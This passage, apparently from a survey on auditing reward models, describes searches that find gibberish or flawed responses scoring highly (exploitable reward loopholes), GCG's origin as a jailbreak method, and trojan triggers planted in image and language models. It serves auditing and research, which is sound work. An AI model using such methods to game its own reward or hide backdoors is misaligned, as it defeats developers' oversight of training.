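The two models in the first table learned from the same preference data, so the difference between "LOVE" and "freedom" must have come from somewhere else. In their 2026 follow-up, Christian, Thompson and colleagues tested whether it came from the language models. They used 54 versions of the prompt, half asking for the best thing and half for the worst. They also used psychologists' word lists for two broad kinds of value: agency words, such as "success" and "freedom", which concern a person's own goals, and communion words, such as "love" and "friends", which concern relationships.

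When the prompt asked for the best thing, the Llama-based reward models ranked agency words higher than the Gemma-based models did, and the Gemma-based models ranked communion words higher. When it asked for the worst thing, both differences reversed. The gap was medium-sized, about 0.4 standard deviations. Among their ten highest-ranked tokens, the Gemma-based models averaged 5 communion words and no agency words, while the Llama-based models averaged 3.7 communion words and 2.3 agency words. Even the Llama-based models had more communion words than agency words in their top ten, so the contrast between "freedom" and "love" is one of degree.

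The same difference appeared in the probabilities that the Gemma and Llama models gave to these words, before and after the companies trained them to follow instructions. To look for other differences, Christian, Thompson and colleagues treated the gap between two language models as a reward. By the formula for the regularised optimum, the reward that would turn a model with probabilities p into one with probabilities q is proportional to log(q/p), plus a constant for each prompt. They could then rank every token by this quantity, as they had by reward.

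As mentioned earlier, the largest of these ratios often belong to junk tokens, so the researchers weighted each ratio by the average of the two probabilities:

weighted log-ratio = ½(p + q) · (log q − log p)

Here is an invented example with natural logarithms.

| Token | p | q | log(q/p) | Weighted log-ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freedom | 0.1 | 0.5 | 1.6 | 0.48 |
| A fragment of code | 10⁻¹² | 10⁻⁹ | 6.9 | 0.0000000035 |

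The plain ratio puts the fragment of code far ahead, and the weighted one makes it vanish.

To check that the weighted score could find a real difference, the researchers trained a copy of Gemma 2 2B to answer such prompts with one of ten words about authority, including "obedience", "tradition" and "hierarchy". They then compared the copy with the original using eight candidate scores. The plain ratio failed to put all ten words in its top ten. Four of the other scores succeeded when the test prompts had the same chat format as the training prompts. With a different format, the best two were the mixture-weighted score and one weighted only by the altered model's probabilities. The researchers preferred the mixture because swapping the two models reverses its ranking.

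When the score was applied to Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B, "Freedom" ranked first on the Llama side, at 0.50. "Love", at −0.39, and the double asterisk that begins bold text, at −0.51, were at the Gemma end. "Freedom" ranked above "Love" in all 21 pairings of a Llama model with a Gemma model, and the gap mostly grew with model size. "Har" and "Cur" also ranked highly on the Llama side, but they are harder to interpret because they are presumably the beginnings of longer words. If "Har" was the start of "Harmony", it belongs with the communion words, so a list of single tokens can hide part of what the models differ on.

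Christian, Thompson and colleagues then trained reward models from Gemma and Llama with the same data and settings, and repeated the exhaustive search after every 1,000 steps. With about 77,000 preference pairs, the gap between the Gemma and Llama models narrowed over roughly the first third of training and then stayed open. About 100,000 pairs from another dataset were needed to bring them close together. A third reward model, built on Qwen, still differed from both after more than 100,000 pairs. A published pair of reward models had a large gap even after more than 630,000 pairs, but their developers had used a training method designed to preserve features of the language model.

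An auditor who studied only the preference data would miss this difference, because the data was identical for both models. Comparing how the two models rank the same corpus could reveal it, but only if the corpus had enough responses about freedom and about love that were otherwise similar.

### Swapping tokens in longer responses

For responses longer than a token or two, auditors can use Greedy Coordinate Gradient, which Zou and colleagues published in 2023 as a way to get chatbots to answer harmful requests. It uses the gradient only to suggest which tokens to try. Here e_a is the embedding of token a, and g_i is the gradient of the reward with respect to the embedding at position i. One iteration goes as follows.

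1. Run the reward model on the current response and work backwards to get g_i for every position.
2. For each position i, with current token a, and each token b in the vocabulary, estimate the gain from replacing a with b as (e_b − e_a) · g_i.
3. At each position, shortlist the tokens with the largest estimated gains, often several hundred of them.
4. Make a batch of new responses, each with one randomly chosen position changed to a token from that position's shortlist.
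5. Score all of them with the reward model and keep the best one.

Suppose the gradient at some position is (2, −1) and the current token's embedding is (1, 1). Switching to a token at (3, 0) has an estimated gain of (2, −1) · (2, −1) = 5, and switching to a token at (2, 1) has an estimated gain of (1, 0) · (2, −1) = 2. These estimates assume that the reward changes at a constant rate between the two embeddings, which is rarely true. When the program scores the two new responses, the first might gain 0.3 and the second 1.1, so it would keep the second. The gradient is still useful because a 20-token response with a vocabulary of 256,000 has about 5 million possible single swaps, and one backward pass gives an estimate for all of them.

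Christian and colleagues adapted the method to search for responses with high or low reward. They needed a modified version for very short responses because the original tended to loop. They ran the search on the 2-billion-parameter Gemma-based model from the first table, usually starting from a row of x's.

| Prompt | Response found | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever? | `** LIFE.` | 9.45 |
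| What, in one word, is the worst thing ever? | `** regret` | 4.56 |
| What is the best thing ever? | `Ultimate answer & undervalued: ** authentic Love.** Keep it imperfections beautiful Cheers friend!` | 9.68 |
| What is the worst thing ever? | `PHD HERE Never measurable, debated,& addressed repeatedly. ** This famous response WINS!` | 7.52 |

Combining "LIFE" with a bold mark and a full stop more than doubled the best single-token reward on the first prompt, which exhaustive search had found to be 4.56. Bold text may raise the reward, or punctuation may raise it by making the answer look complete. One of the longer strings contains praise for itself, a claim to a doctorate, capital letters, an exclamation mark and the idea that the question has no measurable answer, and we can't tell from its reward which of these mattered.

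Patterns across several searches are better evidence than any one string. Christian and colleagues noticed that responses calling the question subjective scored well on prompts for both the best thing and the worst thing, while fragments of code scored badly on both, as low as −16.97. "Jews" appeared in the lowest-scoring short strings for both "greatest" and "worst", which the researchers connect with the low rewards for group names in the one-token search. The result is less troubling for "worst", because most people would want a reward model to give a very low score to a response that names an ethnic or religious group as the worst thing ever.

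People don't write strings like these, so they wouldn't turn up in a corpus, and separate tests are needed to learn whether they reveal anything about how the reward scores ordinary responses. The strings also depend on where the search began. When it started from a sensible statement that there is no objectively best thing, it ended at garbled text that still described the matter as subjective, with a reward of 9.34 instead of 9.68. Swapping tokens doesn't change the length of the text, so the auditor has to set the length in advance and run the search at several lengths to detect a preference for long responses.

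### The frontier between score and fluency

One way to get more readable text is to make the search pay for improbable tokens. Thompson and colleagues looked for the text t, n tokens long, that maximises

f(t) − λ · (average of −log P(token) over the n tokens)

where f is the score, P(token) is the probability that a language model gives each token after the ones before it, and λ sets the price. The average in brackets is the cross-entropy. Its exponential, the perplexity, is easier to picture, since a perplexity of 100 means that the text is as hard to predict, on average, as a choice among 100 equally likely tokens.

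For a reward model, if P comes from the reference model, multiplying the cross-entropy by n gives −log π₀(t), the response's negative log-probability. Setting λ = n/β then turns the expression into r + (1/β) log π₀, which is highest for the response that is most probable under the regularised optimum. An auditor can use this value if they know roughly how hard the developer will optimise. The most probable response may still be unusual, because a policy spreads its probability over many others.

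In most audits nobody knows the right λ, so Thompson and colleagues search with eight values at once, from 0.1 to 10, and keep one text for each. In every round, the program makes 32 variants of each text through gradient-guided swaps, then keeps the best of the 256 variants for each λ. Every 30 rounds, it discards all but one of the texts and builds up the set again, which helps it to escape from dead ends. A run of 300 rounds took about 200 seconds on one graphics processor. The result is a frontier, a series of texts for which the search found no way to raise the score without reducing fluency.

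Their experiments used Pythia-12B, an open language model, not a reward model. In one, they scored text by the logit of "dog" as the next token minus the highest logit of any other token, and the text could not contain "dog".

| Text | Perplexity | Lead of "dog" |
|---|---|---|
| animaux can range from those that can quickly startle a | 72 | −1.58 |
| animaux can range from those that can quickly startle your | 91 | 0.97 |
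| canine not running is shown by 1. >The | 208 | 3.24 |
| canine not running and shown by 1. >The | 341 | 3.59 |

The highest-scoring text was mostly stray symbols, with a lead of 4.62 and a perplexity of 18,840. Going from the first text to the third roughly triples the perplexity and raises the lead by 4.8 points, while going from the third to the symbols multiplies the perplexity by 90 and raises the lead by only 1.4 points. A frontier like this shows an auditor which part of a score nearly ordinary text can achieve ("canine" makes "dog" likely, as expected) and which part requires nonsensical text.

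Text can meet a perplexity limit without being good English. Thompson and colleagues treated a cross-entropy below 6, or a perplexity below about 400, as normal because 12-token extracts from a large collection of text had a mean cross-entropy of 3.7 with a standard deviation of 1.1. All four texts in the table meet this limit. Extracts that short often begin in the middle of a sentence, so even normal ones are hard to predict.

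They also compared the search directly with dataset exemplars, using a neuron in Pythia that responded strongly to phrases such as "for example". They took the neuron's 64 highest-scoring extracts from 500 million tokens of text and ran the search 60 times. At a cross-entropy of 4, which is quite ordinary, the search found activations 1 to 1.5 units higher than those in the corpus. It also found triggers that would be rare in any corpus, such as the misspelling "exmaple" and the doubled phrase "ie for example". But phrases about examples accounted for most activations only above 5. Below that, the neuron responded to many other things, which a search for the maximum misses.

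The search did less well in a wider test, in which the researchers chose 50 random directions in the network's internal vectors at each of seven layers and looked for text that pointed as far as possible in each. With no limit on fluency, the search beat the best of 100 million tokens of real text. When they kept only results with a cross-entropy below 6, the real text did slightly better. A reward is also a direction in a final vector, as the experiments with BERT illustrated, though it is learned rather than random. If the result carries over to rewards, a fluent search adds to a large corpus mostly by finding unusual text. For ordinary text, the main reason to prefer the search is that a few runs can take less compute than scoring 100 million tokens.

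Single runs are unreliable. Over the 60 runs on the "example" neuron, the highest activation varied from 2.4 to 10.2, so an auditor who ran the search once might have concluded that the neuron barely responded to anything. This is partly because the method swaps one token at a time. If a word consists of two tokens, changing either one alone usually produces nonsense, and the fluency penalty then keeps the search from reaching a better word. *ContextBench* (2025) describes later versions that produce more fluent text by using a language model to suggest changes or fill in gaps.

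The fluency penalty may also matter less than expected. In *ADAPT* (2026), three raters judged texts that activated 60 internal features of a language model. Texts with higher activation were easier to interpret (correlation 0.645), even when the search had no fluency penalty, and adding a penalty with a weight of 1 did not significantly change the ratings. However, each of those features tends to represent one recognisable thing, while a reward combines many attributes, so an auditor of a reward model still has good reason to look along the whole frontier.

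### Using a language model as the searcher

A language model already writes fluent text, so an auditor can have it write the response and use the reward to steer it. Pathmanathan and Huang (2025), in *Reward Models Can Improve Themselves*, do this one token at a time in a method called REFORM. It looks for bad responses that get a high reward and good responses that get a low one. To find a bad response with a high reward, it begins with a language model trained on preference data in which someone has swapped the preferred and rejected responses, so that the model tends to write bad answers. At each step, this model proposes its five most probable next tokens, and the program picks the token b that maximises

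r(x, y + b) + α · log P(b)

where y is the response so far and α sets the weight on fluency. To find a good response with a low reward, REFORM uses a model trained on the original preferences and chooses tokens that lower the reward. (The published formula for this second case minimises the reward plus the fluency term. With a positive α, that would favour improbable tokens, so the sign should presumably be negative.)

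Every token comes from the model's top five candidates, which keeps the text much closer to what a chatbot might write than token swapping does. When Pathmanathan and Huang allowed ten or more candidates, they found more bad responses with high rewards, but the text became harder to read.

The method scores unfinished responses, which is a weakness because reward models learn from complete ones. *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* reports that the scores of standard models are largely incoherent until near the end of a response, so the early steps of the search may be close to guesswork. The search will miss failures as a result, but it shouldn't produce false ones as long as the auditor rescores the finished response, as Pathmanathan and Huang did before using any example.

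The tests of REFORM used reward models trained on two datasets about harmful requests. One prompt asked for an efficient way to steal and share someone's personal data. The dataset's preferred and rejected responses both complied, with rewards of 3.4 and 2.8 respectively. REFORM produced a third compliant response, full of misspellings and invented terms such as "malvertization", which had a reward of 6.0. Since all three responses comply, the high reward probably has something to do with the wording, although the misspellings are only one of the differences.

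Another example is much harder to interpret. When asked how to launch a cyberattack on a bank, REFORM generated a refusal with capital letters scattered through its words, which received a reward of −1.2. Pathmanathan and Huang label the problem as capitalisation. But the dataset's preferred and rejected responses, with rewards of 3.3 and 2.1, both explained how to carry out the attack. The reward model may therefore have penalised the refusal itself, which would be a far more serious fault than penalising odd capitals. The researchers acknowledge that their method finds failures but not the reasons for them.

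Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, use reinforcement learning instead of steering each token. They train a language model to write responses that one reward model, the target, scores highly and a second reward model scores very low. For a prompt x and response y, the searching model earns

R₁(x, y) − λ · R₂(x, y) if R₁(x, y) > T(x), and R₁(x, y) − C otherwise

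where R₁ is the target's score, R₂ is the second model's score, and T(x) is the target's average score for ordinary responses to that prompt. The constant C makes any response below this threshold earn less than any response above it. The second reward model is there because optimising against the target alone mostly produced decent answers with small quirks, such as too much formatting.

Bukharin and colleagues paired each response they found with an ordinary one. They counted a search as successful if the target scored the found response higher but a judge preferred the ordinary one. Four people judged 50 pairs for each method without knowing where the responses came from, and two language models judged a larger set.

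| Target reward model | Success, human judges | DeepSeek-R1 as judge | Llama 405B as judge | Flaw in the responses found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 100% | 99% | 99% | Repeats the prompt |
| Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Reward | 83% | 71% | 24% | Gibberish in the middle of a long text |
| Nemotron-4-340B-Reward | 79% | 76% | 82% | No punctuation |

When the researchers simply trained a policy on the target's reward for three times as long as usual, the human judges counted between 18% and 24% of its responses as successes. The large gap between human judges and Llama 405B for the 70-billion-parameter target is a reason for caution about automated judging, because a language model may miss gibberish buried in a long text as easily as a reward model does.

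Someone reading top-scoring real responses could easily miss these flaws, since few chatbots repeat the question back or leave out every full stop. Responses that wrongly scored high on one reward model seldom did so on another, so auditors have to repeat the search for each model.

The target may not reward the flaws. Bukharin and colleagues tried values of λ between 8 and 12, with both scores on the same scale, so above the threshold, lowering the second model's score by a point improves the search objective about ten times as much as raising the target's score by a point. A response without punctuation only has to stay above the target's average. Missing punctuation might raise the 340-billion-parameter model's score, or it might have no effect. An auditor could find out by restoring the punctuation and scoring the response again.

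The researchers point out that the method will also miss any flaw that both reward models share. It also tends to find the same flaw many times. When they added the responses to the training data as rejected examples, about 1,000 gave the best results. Adding more made the final policy worse, probably because the examples were too alike. After two rounds of this retraining, the search stopped succeeding, and policies could train on the new reward for two to three times as many steps before quality began to fall. This is some evidence that the flaws, or related weaknesses, had mattered during ordinary training. The procedure took about three times as much computing as standard training.

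A language model can also search far outside fluent text if its output is scrambled. In *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish*, Zhang, Huo and colleagues (2026) changed which token the reward model receives for each token the searching model writes. In one version, the two models had different vocabularies, and the reward model interpreted each token number using its own. In the other, they shared a vocabulary, and the researchers shuffled it at random. The searching model's learned grammar then no longer produced grammatical text.

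The target was Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, which ranked first on RewardBench 2. It gave reference answers written by GPT-5 an average reward of 17.5. The gibberish averaged 33.6 with the different vocabularies and 43.8 with the shuffled one. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, if gibberish scored 33.6 and a sensible answer to the same prompt scored 17.5, the probability that people prefer the sensible answer would be about one in ten million.

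## Which examples help a person predict the model

An auditor studies examples to predict how a model will score inputs that nobody has checked. Between 2020 and 2025, several research groups tested how well examples help people make such predictions. They showed people top-scoring photographs or synthesised images, then asked which of two new pictures would produce a stronger response in an image classifier or in one unit inside it.

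### Choosing between two photographs

*Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (Borowski, Zimmermann et al., 2020) tested units inside GoogLeNet. In the main version of the task, a participant saw nine reference images that activated a unit strongly and nine that activated it weakly. These were either ImageNet photographs or images synthesised by the Fourier method. The participant then saw two new photographs, one from each end of the unit's activation range, and picked the one that activated it strongly, which they would get right 50% of the time by guessing.

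| Reference images | Participants | Accuracy with photographs | Accuracy with synthesised images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine strong and nine weak, first experiment | 10 | 92% | 82% |
| Nine strong and nine weak, second experiment | 23 | 91% | 72% |
| One strong, second experiment | 23 | 73% | 65% |

The margins of error were between 2 and 5 points. People did little better than chance without any reference images, so the synthesised images did help. Borowski and colleagues had included photographs only as a simple baseline and were surprised that they helped more. People who saw photographs were also more confident and gave their correct answers about 3.7 seconds sooner. Experience with neural networks made no significant difference, and neither did choosing units known for producing clear synthesised images.

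In the second experiment, going from one reference image to eighteen added 18 points for photographs but only 7 for synthesised images. Three participants said the weakly activating images were important to their decisions.

The task favored photographs, though, because the two test pictures came from the same collection as the reference photographs and from the same extremes of the ranking. Suppose a unit responds to stripes, and its top photographs all show footballers in striped shirts with a ball on grass. A participant can correctly choose another footballer over a teapot without knowing whether the shirt, the ball or the grass matters. A choice between a zebra and a ball on a beach would test that knowledge, but the task would rarely include such a pair.

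Borowski and colleagues anticipated this objection and replied that explanations of a network are mainly meant to show how it behaves on natural inputs. That is a good answer for an auditor whose reward model will filter forum posts, but a weaker one for a developer who will train a policy on the reward. The researchers also acknowledged making the task as easy as possible, and that people might do worse on pairs with more similar activations. A reward model often has to choose between two fairly good responses, which is closer to that harder case.

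### Covering part of a photograph

Olah and colleagues argue that synthesised images isolate the causes of a response. If so, the images should help people predict how the response changes when part of a picture disappears. Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues tested this with 323 crowdworkers, again using GoogLeNet, in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* (2021).

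They took a photograph that strongly activated a unit and made two copies, each with a plain square covering part of it. In one copy the square was where it reduced the activation most, and in the other where it reduced it least. Participants chose the copy that still activated the unit more strongly. Each person saw one of the following:

- nine photographs
- nine synthesised images
- five photographs and four synthesised images
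- nine photographs blurred everywhere except in the most important patch
- no references.

People were right 60% of the time without references and 66% to 68% of the time with them, depending on the kind of reference. Accuracy did not differ significantly between kinds, including the mixed set. The two lead researchers, who had designed the task, also took it and did only 1 to 6 points better than the crowdworkers.

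The gain from references is even smaller when measured against simple rules. Always choosing the copy in which the main object is less hidden is correct 63% of the time, and so is always choosing the copy whose square hides the less varied patch of pixels. People who saw references did only 3 to 5 points better than these rules, which require no knowledge of the unit.

Photographs lost their lead in the new task. The change of participants doesn't seem to be the reason, because photographs led again when Zimmermann and colleagues gave crowdworkers the earlier task. More likely, photographs lost their lead because both copies in the new task come from the same photograph, so participants can't pick the right one by its general resemblance to the reference photographs. That resemblance probably accounted for some of the earlier lead.

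Synthesised images did no better than photographs on a task about causes, which is disappointing. But a square of fixed size is a crude way to remove a cause, because it may hide half a shirt and half a ball together. The two positions were also the most and least damaging ones available, so participants mostly had to tell an important region from an unimportant one. They rarely had to decide which of two things that usually appear together was responsible.

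### What better synthesis changed

Both experiments used the Fourier method, which dates from 2017. Fel and colleagues ran a similar test on their own method, MACO, using the scores of 19 classes in three networks. They recruited 191 people and analysed the answers of 174, excluding 17 who did significantly worse than chance.

The task was too easy in a pilot with 42 people. The second square was placed where it had the least effect, which was often on the background, and people with no references were right 83% of the time. For the main study, Fel and colleagues put the second square on a different object or on another part of the same object.

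Compared with seeing no references, seeing MACO's images multiplied the odds of a right answer by about 2.5, or by 2.0 when a mask hid their less important parts. The Fourier method's estimated factor was about 1.3, which was not significantly different from no effect. If people without references were right 60% of the time, a factor of 2.5 would raise that to 79% and a factor of 1.3 to 66%. MACO was significantly better than the Fourier method with or without the mask. The newest of the three networks, a vision transformer, was the hardest to predict.

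It is less clear how much an auditor would gain from these images. The classes included peacock, broccoli and computer mouse. Someone who recognises a peacock in the synthesised image can use ordinary knowledge of peacocks to decide which part of the photograph matters. The control group saw only a blank space, whereas an auditor already knows the name of the class. The result may therefore show mainly that MACO's images are recognisable. An auditor wants to learn what they couldn't guess from the name, such as that every synthesised dumbbell came with an arm.

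Görgün and colleagues later compared VITAL, their method of matching the activations of real images, with both older methods. They tested 42 people on four class outputs and nine internal neurons of ResNet50, with the following accuracies.

| Reference images | Class outputs | Internal neurons |
|---|---|---|
| VITAL | 100% | 95% |
| MACO | 93% | 89% |
| Fourier | 90% | 87% |

The Fourier method did far better here than the roughly 67% that Zimmermann and colleagues measured, so this version of the task was probably much easier. The study had no group without references, so it can't show how much easier. On class outputs, VITAL scored 100%, only four answers out of 42 more than the Fourier method. DeepInversion, an earlier method that also uses feature statistics, scored 100% on classes too.

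A separate study with 58 people gives stronger evidence that VITAL's images are easier to understand. Participants described a synthesised image in their own words, without seeing a label, and a language model measured how close each description was to the name of the class. The median similarity for VITAL was more than 0.2 higher than for the other methods.

Better synthesis produces images that people find easier to interpret, but neither MACO's study nor VITAL's included photographs as references, so they don't show whether the best synthesised images now help more than real ones. VITAL would also be an awkward test case, because for an internal neuron it starts from the 50 real image patches that activate the neuron most and builds a picture with similar activations. Any success would be partly due to those real examples.

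### Triggers that are missing from the data

People can't learn from photographs how a network responds to a feature that none of the photographs contains. Casper, Li and colleagues (2023) designed a test of this problem in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*. They planted faults, called trojans, in ResNet50 by continuing to train it on ImageNet with a small share of the images altered. Each trojan made the network give a wrong class whenever a certain feature, the trigger, was present. Since the researchers knew all the triggers, they could check whether people identified them correctly.

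| Kind of trigger (four of each) | Example | How often the triggers worked |
|---|---|---|
| A small picture pasted into the image | A smiley emoji makes anything a bullfrog | 92% to 98% |
| A visual style applied to the whole image | Jaguar markings make anything a vizsla, a breed of dog | 82% to 100% |
| An object that occurs naturally in photographs | A fork makes anything a cicada | 31% to 43% |

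Accuracy on ordinary photographs fell by only 2.9 percentage points, so a normal test set would have given little warning.

The researchers then tried nine methods of synthesising images to reveal the triggers. For each method, 100 people looked at ten images per trigger and picked the trigger from eight options, so random guessing would be right 12.5% of the time. No method raised average accuracy above 50%. Three of the best methods search for a patch that changes the classification when pasted into other photographs. Visualising the class score was also among the best when a small auxiliary network drew the image, but among the worst with the Fourier method. No method let people reliably identify the style triggers. Showing people the output of all nine methods gave the highest accuracy, though not by a statistically significant margin.

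These figures may overstate how well the methods work. People choosing among eight options may pick the right one because it looks slightly more like a patch of noise than the others. Casper and colleagues suspect this happened with one method and some of the style triggers. They also warn that planted triggers tend to be unusually strong associations, so naturally occurring faults may be harder to find.

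The image with the highest cicada score is probably a picture of cicadas, so a search for it may never arrive at a fork. *The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition* (Casper, Yun and colleagues, 2024) describes this difficulty in a contest based on the same network. One team found that maximising the logit tended to hide the planted triggers behind the normal features of the class. Two other teams penalised resemblance to the target class, so the search had to find something else that raised its score. An auditor looking for loopholes can do the same by starting from ordinary inputs of another kind and searching for a small addition that changes the result.

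The contest also included four natural triggers that the organisers had kept secret: a spoon, a carrot, a chair and a potted plant. Two of the five teams identified all four. One synthesised patches. The other used no images. It estimated how strongly each word in a long list affected a class score, then compared this with the same estimate for a network without planted triggers. An auditor would need a suitable clean model to copy that approach. The teams were researchers who could use any method, so their guesses don't show how well other people would have read the same evidence.

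Neither the benchmark nor the contest tested simple inspection of photographs, and the natural triggers were in fact present in the data. Casper and colleagues relabelled about one training image in 1,500 for each of these triggers. If forks are equally common in ImageNet's 50,000 validation photographs, about 33 of those contain one, and the network would classify about ten of them as cicadas. The same set has 50 real cicada photographs. The nine photographs with the highest cicada scores would probably all show insects, but someone who looked further down the ranking might notice the dinner plates in the fork photographs.

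*The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) divides the range between zero and a feature's highest activation into ten equal intervals and draws random examples from each. An auditor could sample the cicada score the same way. This would help a person predict the model, but it would not reveal the pasted emoji or the style triggers, which don't occur in clean photographs at any score.

Real and synthesised examples can also be combined. For a method called SNAFUE, Casper and colleagues synthesised patches that pushed a photograph towards the wrong class. They then searched 265,457 real image patches, shortlisted 300 that produced similar activations inside the network, and kept the ten that changed the classification most when pasted in. In one case, they found that adding a cat to a picture of a photocopier could make a network classify it as a printer. A person can describe a cat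 much more easily than a synthesised patch, and pasting in the real patch confirms that it affects the score. But the method can miss a trigger even when it is in the collection. When the researchers added the four pasted triggers to the real patches, SNAFUE returned the right one for only two of them.

In a similar contest for language models, competitors received the outputs that planted triggers would produce and had to recover the triggers. According to *Trojan Detection in Large Language Models* (2024), finding some prompt that produced the output was much easier than finding the planted one, and competitors had trouble telling the two apart. An auditor who searches for such prompts can therefore find a real weakness in the model and still learn nothing about the association they were looking for.

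### Running the same test on a reward model

None of these experiments with people used a language reward model, so the results may not carry over to one. A person can take in nine photographs at a glance, but comparing nine long responses takes effort, and a garbled string from a token search may be harder to interpret than a strange picture. ARGO tested how well rubrics drawn from real responses predict a reward model's choices, but it used a language model as the judge and did not give it strings found by search for comparison.

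An auditor can run a small version of the test before relying on either kind of example. One group of people reads the highest and lowest responses from a corpus, another reads the results of several searches, a third reads some of each, and a fourth reads nothing. Everyone then predicts which of two new responses to the same prompt will get the higher reward. People already know that helpful answers usually score higher than unhelpful ones, so without the fourth group the auditor could mistake common sense for insight into the model, as the 83% in MACO's pilot shows.

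The choice of test pairs matters as much as the choice of examples. If a developer will train a policy on the reward, the auditor should include outputs from a policy already partly trained on it, and pairs that separate attributes which usually go together, such as an accurate answer in plain prose and an inaccurate one with headings. Each group has to give about 740 independent answers for an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 60% to 67%, roughly the effect that Zimmermann and colleagues found.

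## Checking whether an optimum is an artifact

Training constrains a model's scores only near its data, so a high score elsewhere may not reflect any learned preference. Suppose a classifier separates lions from other animals by one feature, x, which is near 1 in photographs of lions and near −1 in the rest, and its score for "lion" exceeds its score for "other" by 4 times x. A typical lion photograph gets a lion probability of 0.98. An image with x = 3 gets 0.999994, although no photograph has an x that high and the image may look nothing like a lion.

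In *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014) bred images for AlexNet, a classifier trained on ImageNet, by changing images at random and keeping the one to which AlexNet assigned the highest probability for each class. One version of the search changed pixels separately and produced static. After 20,000 rounds, its median probability was 22%, but it reached 99% for 45 of the 1,000 classes. Another version built images from simple functions of position, which tend to give regular patterns. Its median was 88% after 5,000 rounds, about the same as for photographs. Nguyen and colleagues had hoped the images would be recognisable, but people who didn't know the class could not recognise them.

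Their main explanation is like the lion example. A classifier divides the whole space of images, and the region it assigns to a class can be much larger than the part that real photographs occupy. But the images still had some features typical of their classes. The "starfish" was orange on watery blue, and the "baseball" had red stitching on white. A single optimum can therefore combine features the network learned with others that don't explain any ordinary score, so an auditor should test its attributes separately where possible. There are five checks.

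| Check | What a pass suggests | What a failure suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat the search from other starting points and with another method | The attribute doesn't depend on one search | The attribute comes from the search, or is one of several ways to score highly |
| Measure the input's probability under a reference model | The data probably constrained scores on similar inputs | The score may be an extrapolation |
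| Compare the model's internal activations with those for natural inputs | The optimum and natural inputs may get their scores in a similar way | The optimum is poor evidence of how natural inputs get their scores |
| Rescore the input with models trained on similar data | The preference comes from something the models share | The high score is peculiar to one set of weights |
| Delete parts and rescore | The deleted part contributed to the score | The part may be debris from the search |

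Failing a check doesn't make the score any less real. A string that fails all five can still get past a filter.

### Repeating the search

Nguyen and colleagues bred images to score as particular digits on a network that reads handwritten digits. Images bred to score as a 1 tended to have vertical bars, and those bred to score as a 2 tended to have a horizontal bar in the lower half. The same kinds of features appeared in 50 other runs, so they pass the check and probably reflect what the network learned about digits.

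An attribute that doesn't recur across runs is harder to interpret. With AlexNet, one run produced similar images for three kinds of lizard, and another run produced a different type of image for the same three. Both types scored highly, so an attribute that appears in only a few runs may still raise the score.

Changing the starting point is not enough to rule out an artifact if the search method favors certain patterns whatever the target. Many of the regular images repeated one element, but functions of position produce repetition for any target, so 50 runs of the same method would all tend to show it. An auditor can measure this bias by running the search on a meaningless score, such as a random weighted sum of the network's final vector. If bold marks appear in 15 of 20 optima for the reward and 14 of 20 for random sums, they are weak evidence of what the reward values.

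Even if several search methods produce optima with the same attribute, that attribute may not affect the scores of ordinary examples. All the methods maximize the same scoring function, and they may all move away from the data in the same direction.

### Measuring how probable the input is

A classifier estimates the probability of a class given an image. Nguyen and colleagues suggested that a model that also estimated the probability of the image itself could discount confident answers about images that rarely occur. In 2014, they had no such model good enough for ImageNet. For text, any language model can estimate the probability of the input.

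The auditor can compute the average log-probability per token for the optimum and for a few hundred ordinary responses to the same prompt. Suppose the ordinary responses average −2.0 with a standard deviation of 0.4. An optimum at −2.3 is within the normal range, but one at −9 is more than 17 standard deviations below the average. An unusually high value is also suspicious, because text that repeats one phrase becomes very easy to predict.

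Passing this check is weaker evidence when the model being audited is a reward model rather than a language model, because text that is likely under the reference model may still be missing from the preference pairs. The auditor should also look for similar responses in the preference data, if the developer will share it. If a string fails the check, the result applies to the string as a whole and not necessarily to each of its attributes.

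### Comparing internal activations

A network can give two inputs the same score while processing them differently. Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024), in *Don't trust your eyes*, tested whether a network processes synthesised images the same way as photographs. They used an unaltered GoogLeNet (also called Inception-V1) and images made by the Fourier method to maximise its class scores. Class scores suited the test because it is clear what each one should respond to, which is rarely true of units deeper inside the network.

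They chose ten classes at random and made ten images for each. They then recorded activations throughout the network, in 138 layers and parts of layers, and measured how similarly two inputs activated each one. Their measure was Spearman's correlation, which compares the ranking of activations from lowest to highest. They made three kinds of comparison:

- two photographs of the same class, which shows how much similarity to hope for
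- two photographs of different classes, which shows how much to expect from unrelated inputs
- a photograph and a synthesised image for the same class.

For each layer, they put the result on a scale from 0 to 1:

(photograph with synthesised image − different classes) / (same class − different classes)

If the correlation in some layer were 0.5 between photographs of the same class, 0.3 between photographs of different classes, and 0.35 between photographs and synthesised images, the result would be (0.35 − 0.3)/(0.5 − 0.3), or 0.25.

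Through roughly the first two-thirds of the network, the similarity score stayed near 0, meaning that a synthesised cat was about as similar to photographs of cats as a photograph of a pizza would be. The score rose only in the last third. Two other similarity measures gave the same result. Geirhos and colleagues would have accepted differences in the earliest layers, which respond to simple edges and textures, but the mismatch extended into layers that respond to parts of objects. They conclude that the synthesised images do not explain how the network processes natural ones.

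Geirhos and colleagues checked whether any unfamiliar image would fail this test by recalculating the two baselines with photographs from other collections. They used ImageNet-V2, which has the same classes but is harder for standard networks, and NINCO, which contains only objects from outside ImageNet's classes. Photographs of the same class in these collections were still more alike than photographs and synthesised images were, except in the last few layers. Ordinary unfamiliarity therefore can't explain the result, though the synthesised images may be much stranger than anything in NINCO.

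The experiment covers one network, ten classes and one method of synthesis. The scale is also unstable where the two baselines are nearly equal, and Geirhos and colleagues left out the few layers where they differed by less than 0.01. If a picture fails the test, an auditor has reason not to treat it as a typical cat, but whiskers in the picture may still affect the cat score. Passing guarantees little, as Geirhos and colleagues acknowledge. VITAL's images would have an advantage on this test because the method builds them to match the activations of photographs.

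For language reward models, Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, made a related comparison. They trained reward models to keep internal information that predicts people's choices and discard the rest. They then collected the internal vectors of responses from a chatbot before reinforcement learning, and measured how far each later response lay from them:

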